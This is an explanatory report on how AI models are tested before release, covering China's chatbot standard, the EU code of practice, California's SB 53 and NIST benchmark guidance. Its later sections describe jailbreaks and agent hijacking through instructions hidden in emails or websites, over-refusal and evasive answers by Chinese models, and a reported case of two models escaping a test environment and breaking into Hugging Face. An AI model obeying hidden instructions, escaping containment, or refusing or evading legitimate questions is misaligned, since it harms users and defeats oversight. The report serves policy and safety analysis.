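The passes also had different effects. At CrowdStrike, the file needed the validator's approval before release, and that approval helped send it straight to customers. The clean scan at Equifax mostly left staff with no reason to look at the portal again. The evidence for false reassurance is therefore stronger at CrowdStrike, where earlier passes took the place of further testing, than at Equifax, which might have overlooked the portal even without a scan.

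This can happen in a large organisation even when nobody is careless. A technician knows that a scan covered certain addresses on a certain day. Managers read in a summary that the scan found no vulnerable systems, and whoever decides what to do next may be told only that "we are not vulnerable". The people furthest from the test know the least about what it left out, yet they have the most power to cancel other work.

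### Certified and breached

Companies that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has 12 main requirements and hundreds of related controls. According to BeyondTrust's *Equifax Data Breach and PCI DSS*, they must be scanned by an approved vendor or examined by a qualified assessor, depending on how many payments they process and how. A company that passes can show its certificate to banks and customers.

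Some companies were breached soon after receiving that certificate. Target's finance chief told the US Senate that assessors had certified the retailer's systems "as recently as September 2013", Digital Transactions reported. Attackers planted malware on its network a few weeks later. The Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* found that Target's assessor, Trustwave, had given clean reviews to at least six other companies that were later breached. Verizon, which investigates breaches and sells PCI assessments, found in 2010 that 21% of breached organisations subject to the standard had passed their last annual assessment, according to Digital Transactions.

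Bob Russo, then general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, replied that victims might have earned a certificate at some point, but he had never seen a business breached while it was compliant. Securosis, a security research firm, angrily rejected this, arguing that if investigators keep finding certified companies out of compliance, the certification process has broken down.

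Verizon's figures support Russo on the narrow point. In ten years of investigating breaches, Verizon (2015) had found no company that was compliant when it was breached. Compliance also lapses quickly. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches* reported that less than a third of companies were still compliant after six months. By 2017, according to eWeek's account of a later Verizon report, 55.4% were still compliant after a year.

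These lapses could mean that companies tidy up for the assessor and then stop, which would be checkbox compliance. But full compliance is also a strict measure. If a company has 300 controls, and each independently has a 0.4% chance of being broken on a given day, all of them will be working only about 30% of the time. An investigator who arrives after a breach will usually find at least one broken control. So Russo's claim is hard to disprove, and it doesn't help customers much, because a customer looking at a certificate from last September can't tell whether the company still meets the standard today.

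The best sign that compliance itself reduces breaches is another Verizon comparison. Dissent (2010), in *Verizon PCI DSS Compliance Study*, reported that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant than others, and that only 22% of organisations were compliant when Verizon first examined them. If 22% of all companies complied but only 11% of breached ones did, compliant companies would suffer breaches at about 44% of the rate of the rest. The comparison can't establish that the standard caused this large difference, because companies that comply probably also have bigger security budgets and better staff. Verizon also sold assessments, so it had an interest in showing that compliance helps. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of required scans from that of the other controls.

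The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) stated that it leaves the investigation of breaches to others, so it is not well placed to settle the question. A release standard for AI models could avoid this gap by requiring developers to report serious failures of models that had passed, along with the results of the checks. The standard's writers could then count the failures that the checks missed.

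### Testing a check with planted faults

OpenTelemetry's test with a deliberately broken input works for security checks too. Antivirus users can run one with the EICAR file, a harmless piece of text that antivirus makers have agreed to detect as a virus. If Equifax had set up a vulnerable Struts page on an isolated server, in a directory like the portal's, its scan would have missed that page too, and staff would have known not to trust the result. Sending harmless encrypted traffic made to look like an attack would have revealed that the traffic monitor was no longer inspecting encrypted traffic. An AI developer could likewise deliberately open a network connection in a test environment and check whether its scan finds the connection.

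The planted fault has to resemble the real ones. If Equifax had planted a vulnerable page at a website's root address, the scanner would have found it, and Equifax would have trusted the scan even more. Someone other than the check's author should therefore choose where to put the fault. CrowdStrike's new tests are more systematic. They try every field in turn, so nobody has to guess that field 21 is the weak one. The tests also have to run in the real sensor, because the old validator would have approved a pattern in field 21 every time.

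A few planted faults give only a rough estimate of a check's catch rate. If a check finds all 10, its true miss rate on faults of that kind could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If it finds 30 out of 30, the limit falls to about 10%. For an AI model, each planted fault may require training a separate version, so most developers will probably have only a few. Even one or two are enough to reveal a check that doesn't work at all, like the scan at Equifax.

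### Recording coverage and releasing in stages

Equifax's staff could have questioned the clean scan if its result had come with a description of what it covered. With invented numbers, such a record might read:

> The March 15 test found no vulnerable systems among the 412 addresses tested. It covered only root addresses, and 38 systems did not respond. There is no inventory of systems that use Struts.

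The last three sentences list the work that remains. They should appear wherever the result is reported, including the summary that managers read. For an AI model, the equivalent record would name the languages, tools and versions of the model that the check didn't try. It should also give the date on which the check last caught a real or planted fault, because a check that has stopped working reports no faults.

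Staged release limits the damage from faults that every check has missed. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the 8 million machines and stopped at the first crashes, about 80,000 would have gone down. This works best for faults that appear quickly. The flaw on Equifax's portal gave no sign for months, so a longer trial would not have helped. A developer that opens a new model to a small group of users can expect to see common failures within days. It is much less likely to learn that the model can help with an attack, because perhaps none of those users will try to use it for one.

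## China's question banks and pass marks for chatbots

A company in China must test a chatbot on questions about politics, discrimination, privacy and other sensitive subjects before opening it to the public. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the number of questions and the pass marks. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025 under the title *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and it took effect on November 1. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it into English.

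### Who has to comply, and with what

The standard mainly applies to generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost every chatbot and image generator open to the public. It is a "recommended" standard, so it isn't legally binding. But the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which are binding, require these services to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The standard describes how to carry out that assessment. When the standard was still a draft, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, predicted in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that it might become binding in practice.

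The standard lists 31 risks, nearly all of which concern what a model says. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

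The standard has no separate category for biological weapons or hacking, although some questions about them could count as content prohibited by law. Its predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had nearly the same numbers. In it, the committee also told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but set no test for any of these. The 2025 standard omits the warning.

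### The tests step by step

A company first builds a list of forbidden keywords and three banks of questions:

| | Minimum size | Must cover | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries | 17 political and discrimination risks | Weekly |
| Content questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks | Monthly |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions to answer | 500 | China's political system, history, culture, ethnic groups, gender, health and similar topics | Monthly |

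The company then draws at least 1,000 of the content questions at random and has people judge the model's answers. It draws at least 1,000 again and judges those answers automatically, using keywords and classifiers (AI models that sort text into categories). In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

For the refusal test, people check the answers to at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

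The 90% mark is in the standard's main text. The refusal marks and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix labelled "for reference", though TC260 had put them in the main text in 2024. On refusals, the main text now requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

Companies also have to repeat the assessment after "important" updates, a word the standard doesn't define. The public record doesn't show whether they do. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* explains that filings list families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, and later versions generally don't appear.

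### What a 90% score allows

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The margin of sampling error is about 1.9 percentage points, so a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89%, just below the 90% pass mark, would pass about one time in six. The standard doesn't limit how often a company may draw a new sample. With five independent draws, the same model would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

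The 90% pass mark is less lax than it sounds for a release gate, because it applies to the model's raw output. The service the public uses adds keyword filters and other controls. The test questions are also about risky subjects, so ordinary users would probably see bad answers much less often than testers do.

A more serious weakness is that the mark is an average over all 31 risks. The bank has to include only 20 questions on each of the seven violations of other people's rights, or 140 out of 2,000. About 70 of those would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model could therefore fail all of these, including every question about privacy, defamation and harm to people's health, and still score 93%. The refusal test might not catch this either, because its questions only have to cover politics and discrimination. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but it would require larger samples,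 because ten questions about privacy are too few to distinguish a model that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 15% of the time.

### A limit on refusing too much

The refusal test has two parts because either one alone would be easy to pass. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first 300 questions, much as the program that always answered "unsafe" did well on R-Judge, but it fails completely on the other 300. The second part also catches crude filters. If a company blocked every prompt containing the word "Tibet", its model would reliably refuse calls for separatism but also refuse to say how high the Tibetan plateau is.

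This is the best idea in the standard, and it would work just as well in tests for dangerous abilities. A list of questions about making pathogens could come with a list of ordinary biology questions of similar difficulty. Without the second list, a developer could improve its score by making the model useless to biologists.

The pairing is a weaker check when the company decides which questions go in which bank. A cautious company can put a borderline question in the bank to refuse, or in neither, and face no penalty when its model refuses it. A company that offers a chatbot for one field has even more discretion. It can drop unrelated topics from the questions to answer, but must then include them among the questions to refuse, so a tax assistant might lose marks for answering a harmless question about Chinese history.

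### Companies write their own questions

The company that wants to release the model writes the test questions, runs the test and judges the answers. It may hire an outside assessor instead, but according to industry insiders who spoke to Bit Wise in 2024, almost nobody had. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but doesn't require the final test to use different questions. So a model might pass because it has learned the answers.

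Even an honest company can turn a fail into a pass through its choice of questions. Suppose a model answers 99% of easy questions acceptably and 80% of hard ones. If half the questions in the bank are hard, the model scores 89.5% and fails, but if 40% are hard, it scores 91.4% and passes.

Something similar happens with tests of ability. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American ones. It was roughly level with models released about two months before it on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but performed more like a model released eight months before it on a set CAISI had fixed in advance.

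These requirements invite checkbox compliance. The main safeguard is that the regulator tests the model too. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing in 2024. Companies hand over their question banks and keyword lists and give the provincial regulator test accounts. If the regulator doesn't like the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. No company formally fails, but some may keep repeating this process for a long time.

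Scholars disagreed about whether this was a licence or a simple registration. Bit Wise concluded that regulators can keep a model offline until it satisfies them. By that account, a model must do more than meet the written standard before it can be released.

The regulator also seems to expect more than the written minimum. NetEase, which sells compliance help, told developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 content questions and show a refusal rate of 97%, because provincial offices often demand higher scores. NetEase has an interest in making the process sound hard, but a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, said companies had to prepare even more questions, with 20,000 to 70,000 to test for safe answers and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline.

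Retesting makes it risky for a company to write easy questions about politics, because a bad answer in the regulator's test could delay the launch. It probably does much less to discourage easy questions about other risks, such as trade secrets. The regulator doesn't publish what it tests, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected it to focus on controlling content.

It is also unclear whether regulators can keep testing this thoroughly. One lawyer said in 2024, when only 190 models had completed the process, that regulators were already struggling with the number of filings. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* put the total at 611 services in November 2025. In its *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) counted 1,245 by the end of October 2026, including 133 added in the previous two months. Another 955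 applications that use an already filed model had completed a separate registration with local offices.

Specialised agencies help companies pass the test, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Stu Woo listed on Ben's Bites, a news site. Their coaching may improve the models or only raise the scores. An outside tester could tell which by asking questions that neither the company nor the agency had seen.

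### Refusals and evasions in Chinese models

Nobody has measured how much the standard changed the models. Many of the models researchers have studied came out before the standard took effect, and the regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't compare models that passed with models it held back. The studies show which kinds of behaviour are compatible with China's rules.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply more cautious or less able. ChatGLM, which refused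 least of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. With so few models, that could be a coincidence, and Pan and Xu don't claim that regulation caused the refusals.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer to identifying a cause by changing one detail of a request at a time. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request when it concerned China than when the same request concerned a foreign or fictional country. They also resisted helping people organise, even for peaceful events in support of the government. That fits a regulatory system built around "social mobilisation", though the experiment can't show at what stage of development the behaviour arose.

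A model that refuses 36% of Pan and Xu's questions could still meet the 5% limit, because a company can leave questions its model refuses out of the 500 it is tested on answering. One of Pan and Xu's questions was about Gao Yu, a journalist who was arrested. Under the main text of the standard, a model should probably answer it, since the question is hardly "obviously extreme". But if the company leaves it out of the 500, a refusal doesn't count toward the limit.

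Evasive answers are even harder to count. The standard doesn't define a refusal, so it is unclear how to score a reply that changes the subject. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models changed the subject more often in Chinese than in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek blocked or returned nothing on 12 topics, 1.9% of those tested. On other topics, its written reasoning contained relevant terms that its final answer left out. An answer with the facts removed can pass the content test because it contains no forbidden material, and the refusal test can still count it as an answer.

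False statements can pass in the same way. One Chinese model gave Pan and Xu an answer that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. The standard lists "false and harmful information" as a risk, but the company decides whether this answer counts.

Outside politics, needless refusals seem to be rare. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese providers, or 0.08%. The main trigger was the name of a Chinese political leader somewhere in a company's documents. Under another model setting, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its developer's own service, including six about Nintendo's annual report, but answered all 20 when the same requests went through an intermediary. These refusals depended on the route as well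 as the model, so a test of the model's raw output could miss refusals that customers would run into.

### Jailbreaks, hijacked agents and dangerous help

The standard treats attacks on a model very differently from forbidden content:

| Risk | What the assessment involves |
|---|---|
| Forbidden content | At least 2,000 sampled answers, plus 300 questions to refuse |
| Needless refusals | 300 questions to answer |
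| Attacks through prompts or injected instructions | A review of documents and monitoring logs |
| Help with hacking or biological weapons | No specific test |

An assessor checks that the company has a plan for detecting attacks and keeps records, but nobody has to attack the model. A separate Chinese standard on machine-learning security covers robustness to attack. According to Bit Wise, it might apply in part to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals.

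In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or other material that an AI agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents built on the American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

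CAISI is part of the US government, China's main rival in AI, and its announcement quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models from their published weights instead of using the company's service. The filters around a filed Chinese service might have stopped some of the attacks. But those filters offer no protection against someone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as bias.

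The jailbreak and hijacking results concern faults that the standard's question banks never tested. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The standard does test political content, but its list of risks reflects the state's interests, so a model is unlikely to lose marks for repeating an official narrative.

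A model's refusal of plain questions is weak evidence that it can resist attacks. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to get around. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts across several fields, including chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The standard lists terrorism as a risk, but a company could pass every question about it and still release a model that helps a terrorist who words the request differently.

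Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did better. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, CAISI (2026) tried 31 public hijacking attacks on the model, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The set-up may explain part of that difference, because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' outer filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers without Z.ai's filters.

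DeepSeek and Z.ai work under the same Chinese rules, yet their models differed widely in how well they resisted attack. The size of the difference is uncertain because the testers used different methods. But a customer couldn't learn from a pass under GB/T 45654-2025 which model was easier to hijack. Someone has to attack the models to find that out, and CAISI's public attacks show that a first attempt can be automated and repeated on every new version.

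## Light tests in the EU code of practice and California's law

The European Union and California both regulate frontier models without setting pass marks like those in China's standard. The EU's code of practice sets out when a light test is enough and when developers need a full evaluation, but leaves the choice of tests to them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and lets the state penalise them for breaking those rules, but it doesn't prescribe any test.

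### Two levels of testing in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to show companies how to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, but CSET explains that regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act.

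The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers testing. During development, companies run "lighter-touch model evaluations", which can be automated and don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. They do this at trigger points, which they have to describe and justify in a written framework. A trigger point can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing power it uses to answer, or its "affordances", such as the tools it can use. Appendix 3 sets the rules for full evaluations:

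| | Light test | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| When | At the company's trigger points | Before the model goes on the market, after material changes, and usually every six months for the company's most capable models |
| Testers | No set qualifications, can be automated | Qualified staff and, in most cases, independent outsiders |
| Effort to draw out abilities | No set level | State of the art, and at least what relevant attackers could manage |
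| Time | No set minimum | 20 business days is enough for most risks |
| Result | Can lead to a broader or full assessment | Decides whether the risks are acceptable |

A model that has passed every light test during training must still undergo the full assessment before release. This avoids the problem in the earlier example, where reviewers relaxed after a pass and more faulty models got through. If a light test misses a dangerous ability, the full assessment may still find it.

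When a light test misses something, the harm can be greater after release. The company has to repeat the full assessment if the model's abilities change materially, but it may be relying on light tests to detect that change. If they miss it, the next full assessment of a leading model could be six months away.

Testers' effort can change a score a great deal. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared the practice of eight AI companies with Appendix 3. One method it found in use was pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task in 20% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five tries about 67% of the time. A quick automated run could therefore greatly understate what a patient attacker could get the model to do.

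### Relief for models like those already assessed

The code requires less of a company when its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company judges this separately for each risk. It must foresee no new way for the harm to occur, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences. The company must also know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. It can then skip the outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

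Here, cheap benchmarks do replace part of an expensive evaluation. But the company has to run them to the standard of a full evaluation, so a quick automated run doesn't qualify.

Even a careful run leaves some uncertainty. If two models each answer a different sample of 400 questions and score about 60%, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 7 percentage points. If the new model scores one point lower than the old one, its true score could still be almost six points higher. A company that treats any difference within the margin as zero would find it easier to get relief with a smaller benchmark, because the margin would be wider. The code's requirement of "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error is meant to prevent this.

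The code also requires a reference model to have completed a full assessment. Otherwise, a company could compare each model only with the previous one, and ten increases of two points would add up to 20 without ever requiring a full assessment. The code makes an exception for models that were on the market before it came out, if the company knows them well and has no other reason to think them unsafe. This exception matters less each year, because a new frontier model is likely to score well above any model from early 2025.

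### METR's template for developers

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has written a framework for an imaginary developer that wants to follow the code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) calls for light tests at these points:

- each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods
- after each phase of post-training, the further training that follows the main run
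- before new teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools
- before the model runs important internal operations
- when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks

A training run that grows from 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations doubles about ten times. Half of the training takes place after the second-to-last doubling, so a company that tested only at doublings could miss a new ability for a long time. The other trigger points partly address this problem.

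The template also uses cheap benchmarks to shift the burden of proof to the company. In METR's August 2025 version, a model is presumed to have reached a dangerous level if it matches, on biology benchmarks, certain earlier models whose developers had already adopted extra safeguards as a precaution. The company can overturn the presumption with better evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices. This is a sensible use of a benchmark that can't measure real-world harm, because a high score leads to safeguards unless the company produces that more expensive evidence.

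The November revision adds requirements from SB 53, reports on the risks of using models inside the company, and a timetable for full assessments every six months. It also has a blunter disclaimer, in which METR states that it doesn't believe the template is state of the art or "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could copy the template to satisfy regulators and still release a dangerous model.

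### Training compute as a legal trigger

Both laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's line is ten times higher. This may be the cheapest trigger in either law, because a developer can estimate the number before training starts. For a model that uses all of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, a common estimate is:

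> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU line. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would cross that line.

Training compute is also hard to dispute. A model can underperform on a benchmark, but that doesn't change the number of operations used to train it. Companies usually have good records of this compute because they have to plan and pay for it.

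Compute doesn't measure danger directly. The extra two trillion tokens in the example would hardly make a safe model dangerous. More importantly, a developer can stay below the compute threshold by using distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all of its training. A model can also become more capable after training if it gets more computing power to work through a problem or make several attempts. The code lists this as a possible trigger for light tests, but only companies already covered by the rules have to run them.

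A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold, let companies contest the presumption quickly and consider thresholds based on what models can do.

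California has less room to adjust which developers its law covers. The California State Assembly's analysis of the final amendments notes that legislators removed the attorney general's power to make such changes. The state's technology department can only send the legislature recommendations each year. The duty to publish a framework applies only to large developers, so a start-up with plenty of investment but less than $500 million in revenue could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without publishing one.

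A standard that uses compute as a first screen should add a second trigger, such as a benchmark score, for models that become capable with less training.

### California's enforceable promises

SB 53 is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. According to Longterm Wiki, developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

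A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This could reward companies for promising less. Suppose two developers publish these commitments:

> A: Before every major release, we will run a laboratory trial with biology novices.
>
> B: We will assess biological risks using appropriate methods.

If Developer A skips one trial, it has clearly broken its promise. Developer B could replace the trial with a short quiz and argue that the quiz was appropriate. A cautious lawyer would recommend B's wording even to a company that planned to run the trial.

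Supporters of disclosure reply that publication exposes weak promises, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare developers' promises and ask why one developer promised so little. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability that officials can monitor and enforce. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that required transparency is the right starting point when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

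This reply works better against missing promises than vague ones. Readers can see that a framework doesn't mention biology, but they can't tell from B's wording whether the company will run a trial or a quiz. They also need a way to find out whether a company kept its promise. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check this, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also found that the law only partly or vaguely met the ten principles used to assess it.

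*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and twelve co-writers (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026), gives a more hopeful account. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

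According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be, and its decision will shape the law for years. That decision will largely determine whether the law can deal with promises like B's. The state could ask each developer to name its tests, say when it will run them and specify which results would lead to a full evaluation. Developers would still choose the tests, but readers could compare them and officials could check whether developers had run them.

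The EU code requires trigger points and measurable levels of risk. But companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) points out. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator sets the limit for catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours.

Researchers could test whether enforceability makes companies more timid about what they promise by comparing their frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect and counting how many specific commitments became vague. The law requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework and the reason for it. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that OpenAI, a large developer, wanted the state to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards.

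### Enforcement since 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe €600 million, far more than a single penalty in California.

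On August 24, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web put the number of recipients at more than 30 in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned the safety of advanced models, and others copyright.

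Regulators still depend heavily on what companies tell them. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (Yicai, 2026). The incident also shows why light tests matter before release, since a model can do damage during development, when its full assessment may not yet be due.

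On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Draft rules would also give officials more time to build a case, because six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year deadline for fines, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

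SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In November, the Carnegie report still described California as beginning to implement the law, with decisions to make about which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. The report also called on the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, which the state will need to verify companies' claims.

### The cost of full evaluations

Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, on the third draft of the EU code, argued that developers were running out of cheap ways to show that a model was safe. A company could ask an early model such as GPT-3 multiple-choice biology questions and conclude from its poor score that it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, but it can't draw that conclusion about a model that scores well.

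The magazine's example was a student who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to build a small nuclear fusion device in his kitchen in 36 hours. A quiz could show that the model gave correct answers about such devices, but not how much faster the student worked with its help. To measure that, a company would need a trial with people or a long simulated task, perhaps with 100 copies of the model. The company would then have to decide whether six successes were enough to pause training or whether to wait for 60.

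The final code partly addresses this objection. Full evaluations lasting 20 business days at each of the ten doublings in the earlier example would take 200 business days, or about nine months. Light tests at those points avoid most of the delay. Companies following the code must also define their risk levels in advance, so they should have decided what six successes mean before they see the result.

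Evaluations before release still take time. If each final evaluation took four weeks, a company that launches a more capable model every eight weeks would spend about half its time on them. The relief for similar models wouldn't help, because each new model is more capable than the last. The company can reuse earlier work that still applies and evaluate one model while it trains the next, but it can't repeat every costly trial for every small update.

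Light tests reduce the number of full evaluations only while some models still do badly on them. Once every new model scores near the top of the biology quiz, every new model needs a full evaluation. The developer then needs a harder light test that can still distinguish between models.

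## NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks

The EU code lets developers decide how to run their light tests. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published draft advice on this in NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks. The advice is voluntary. It explains how to choose and run a benchmark and how to report the score, but doesn't name benchmarks that a model has to pass.

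CAISI, the part of NIST that tested the DeepSeek models, wrote the draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It is intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, whether they work for developers, companies that use the systems or outside evaluators.

### From objective to report

The draft has three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the practices in each. To see how these practices work, suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model is better than the last one at finding flaws in software.

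The developer first defines what it wants to measure, since "better" could refer to the average result or to the best of many attempts. The draft notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on the best or worst case. A developer worried about misuse should care about the best attempt, because an attacker can keep trying.

Next, the developer looks for a benchmark that fits this objective. A set of programs with planted flaws would fit much better than a quiz about computer security. The developer also has to consider contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the test material in training.

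Before running the test, the developer chooses the wording of the instructions, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts at each task. Under the draft, evaluators should balance fair comparison, realism, cost and the effort to get the model's best performance. These aims can conflict. If engineers spend a week improving the instructions for the new model, they learn more about what it can do, but the comparison with the old model is fair only if they do the same for the old one. Evaluators also have to look for bugs in the test, such as a wrong answer key.

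Finally, the developer reports the score with its uncertainty, considers publishing the results for individual tasks and limits its claims to what it measured. Compare these two statements:

> With the same tools and five attempts per program, the new model found 62 of 100 planted flaws and the old one found 51. The new model does not pose a cybersecurity risk.

The benchmark supports the first statement. The second would need evidence about real attackers and the safeguards around the model.

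In its draft guidance, NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured, stable tasks with answers that software can verify, according to Executive Gov, a news site about US government business. They are weaker when the answer is a matter of judgement, when conditions keep changing or when people work alongside the model. NIST recommends them mainly as a practical option for organisations short of time, expertise or money.

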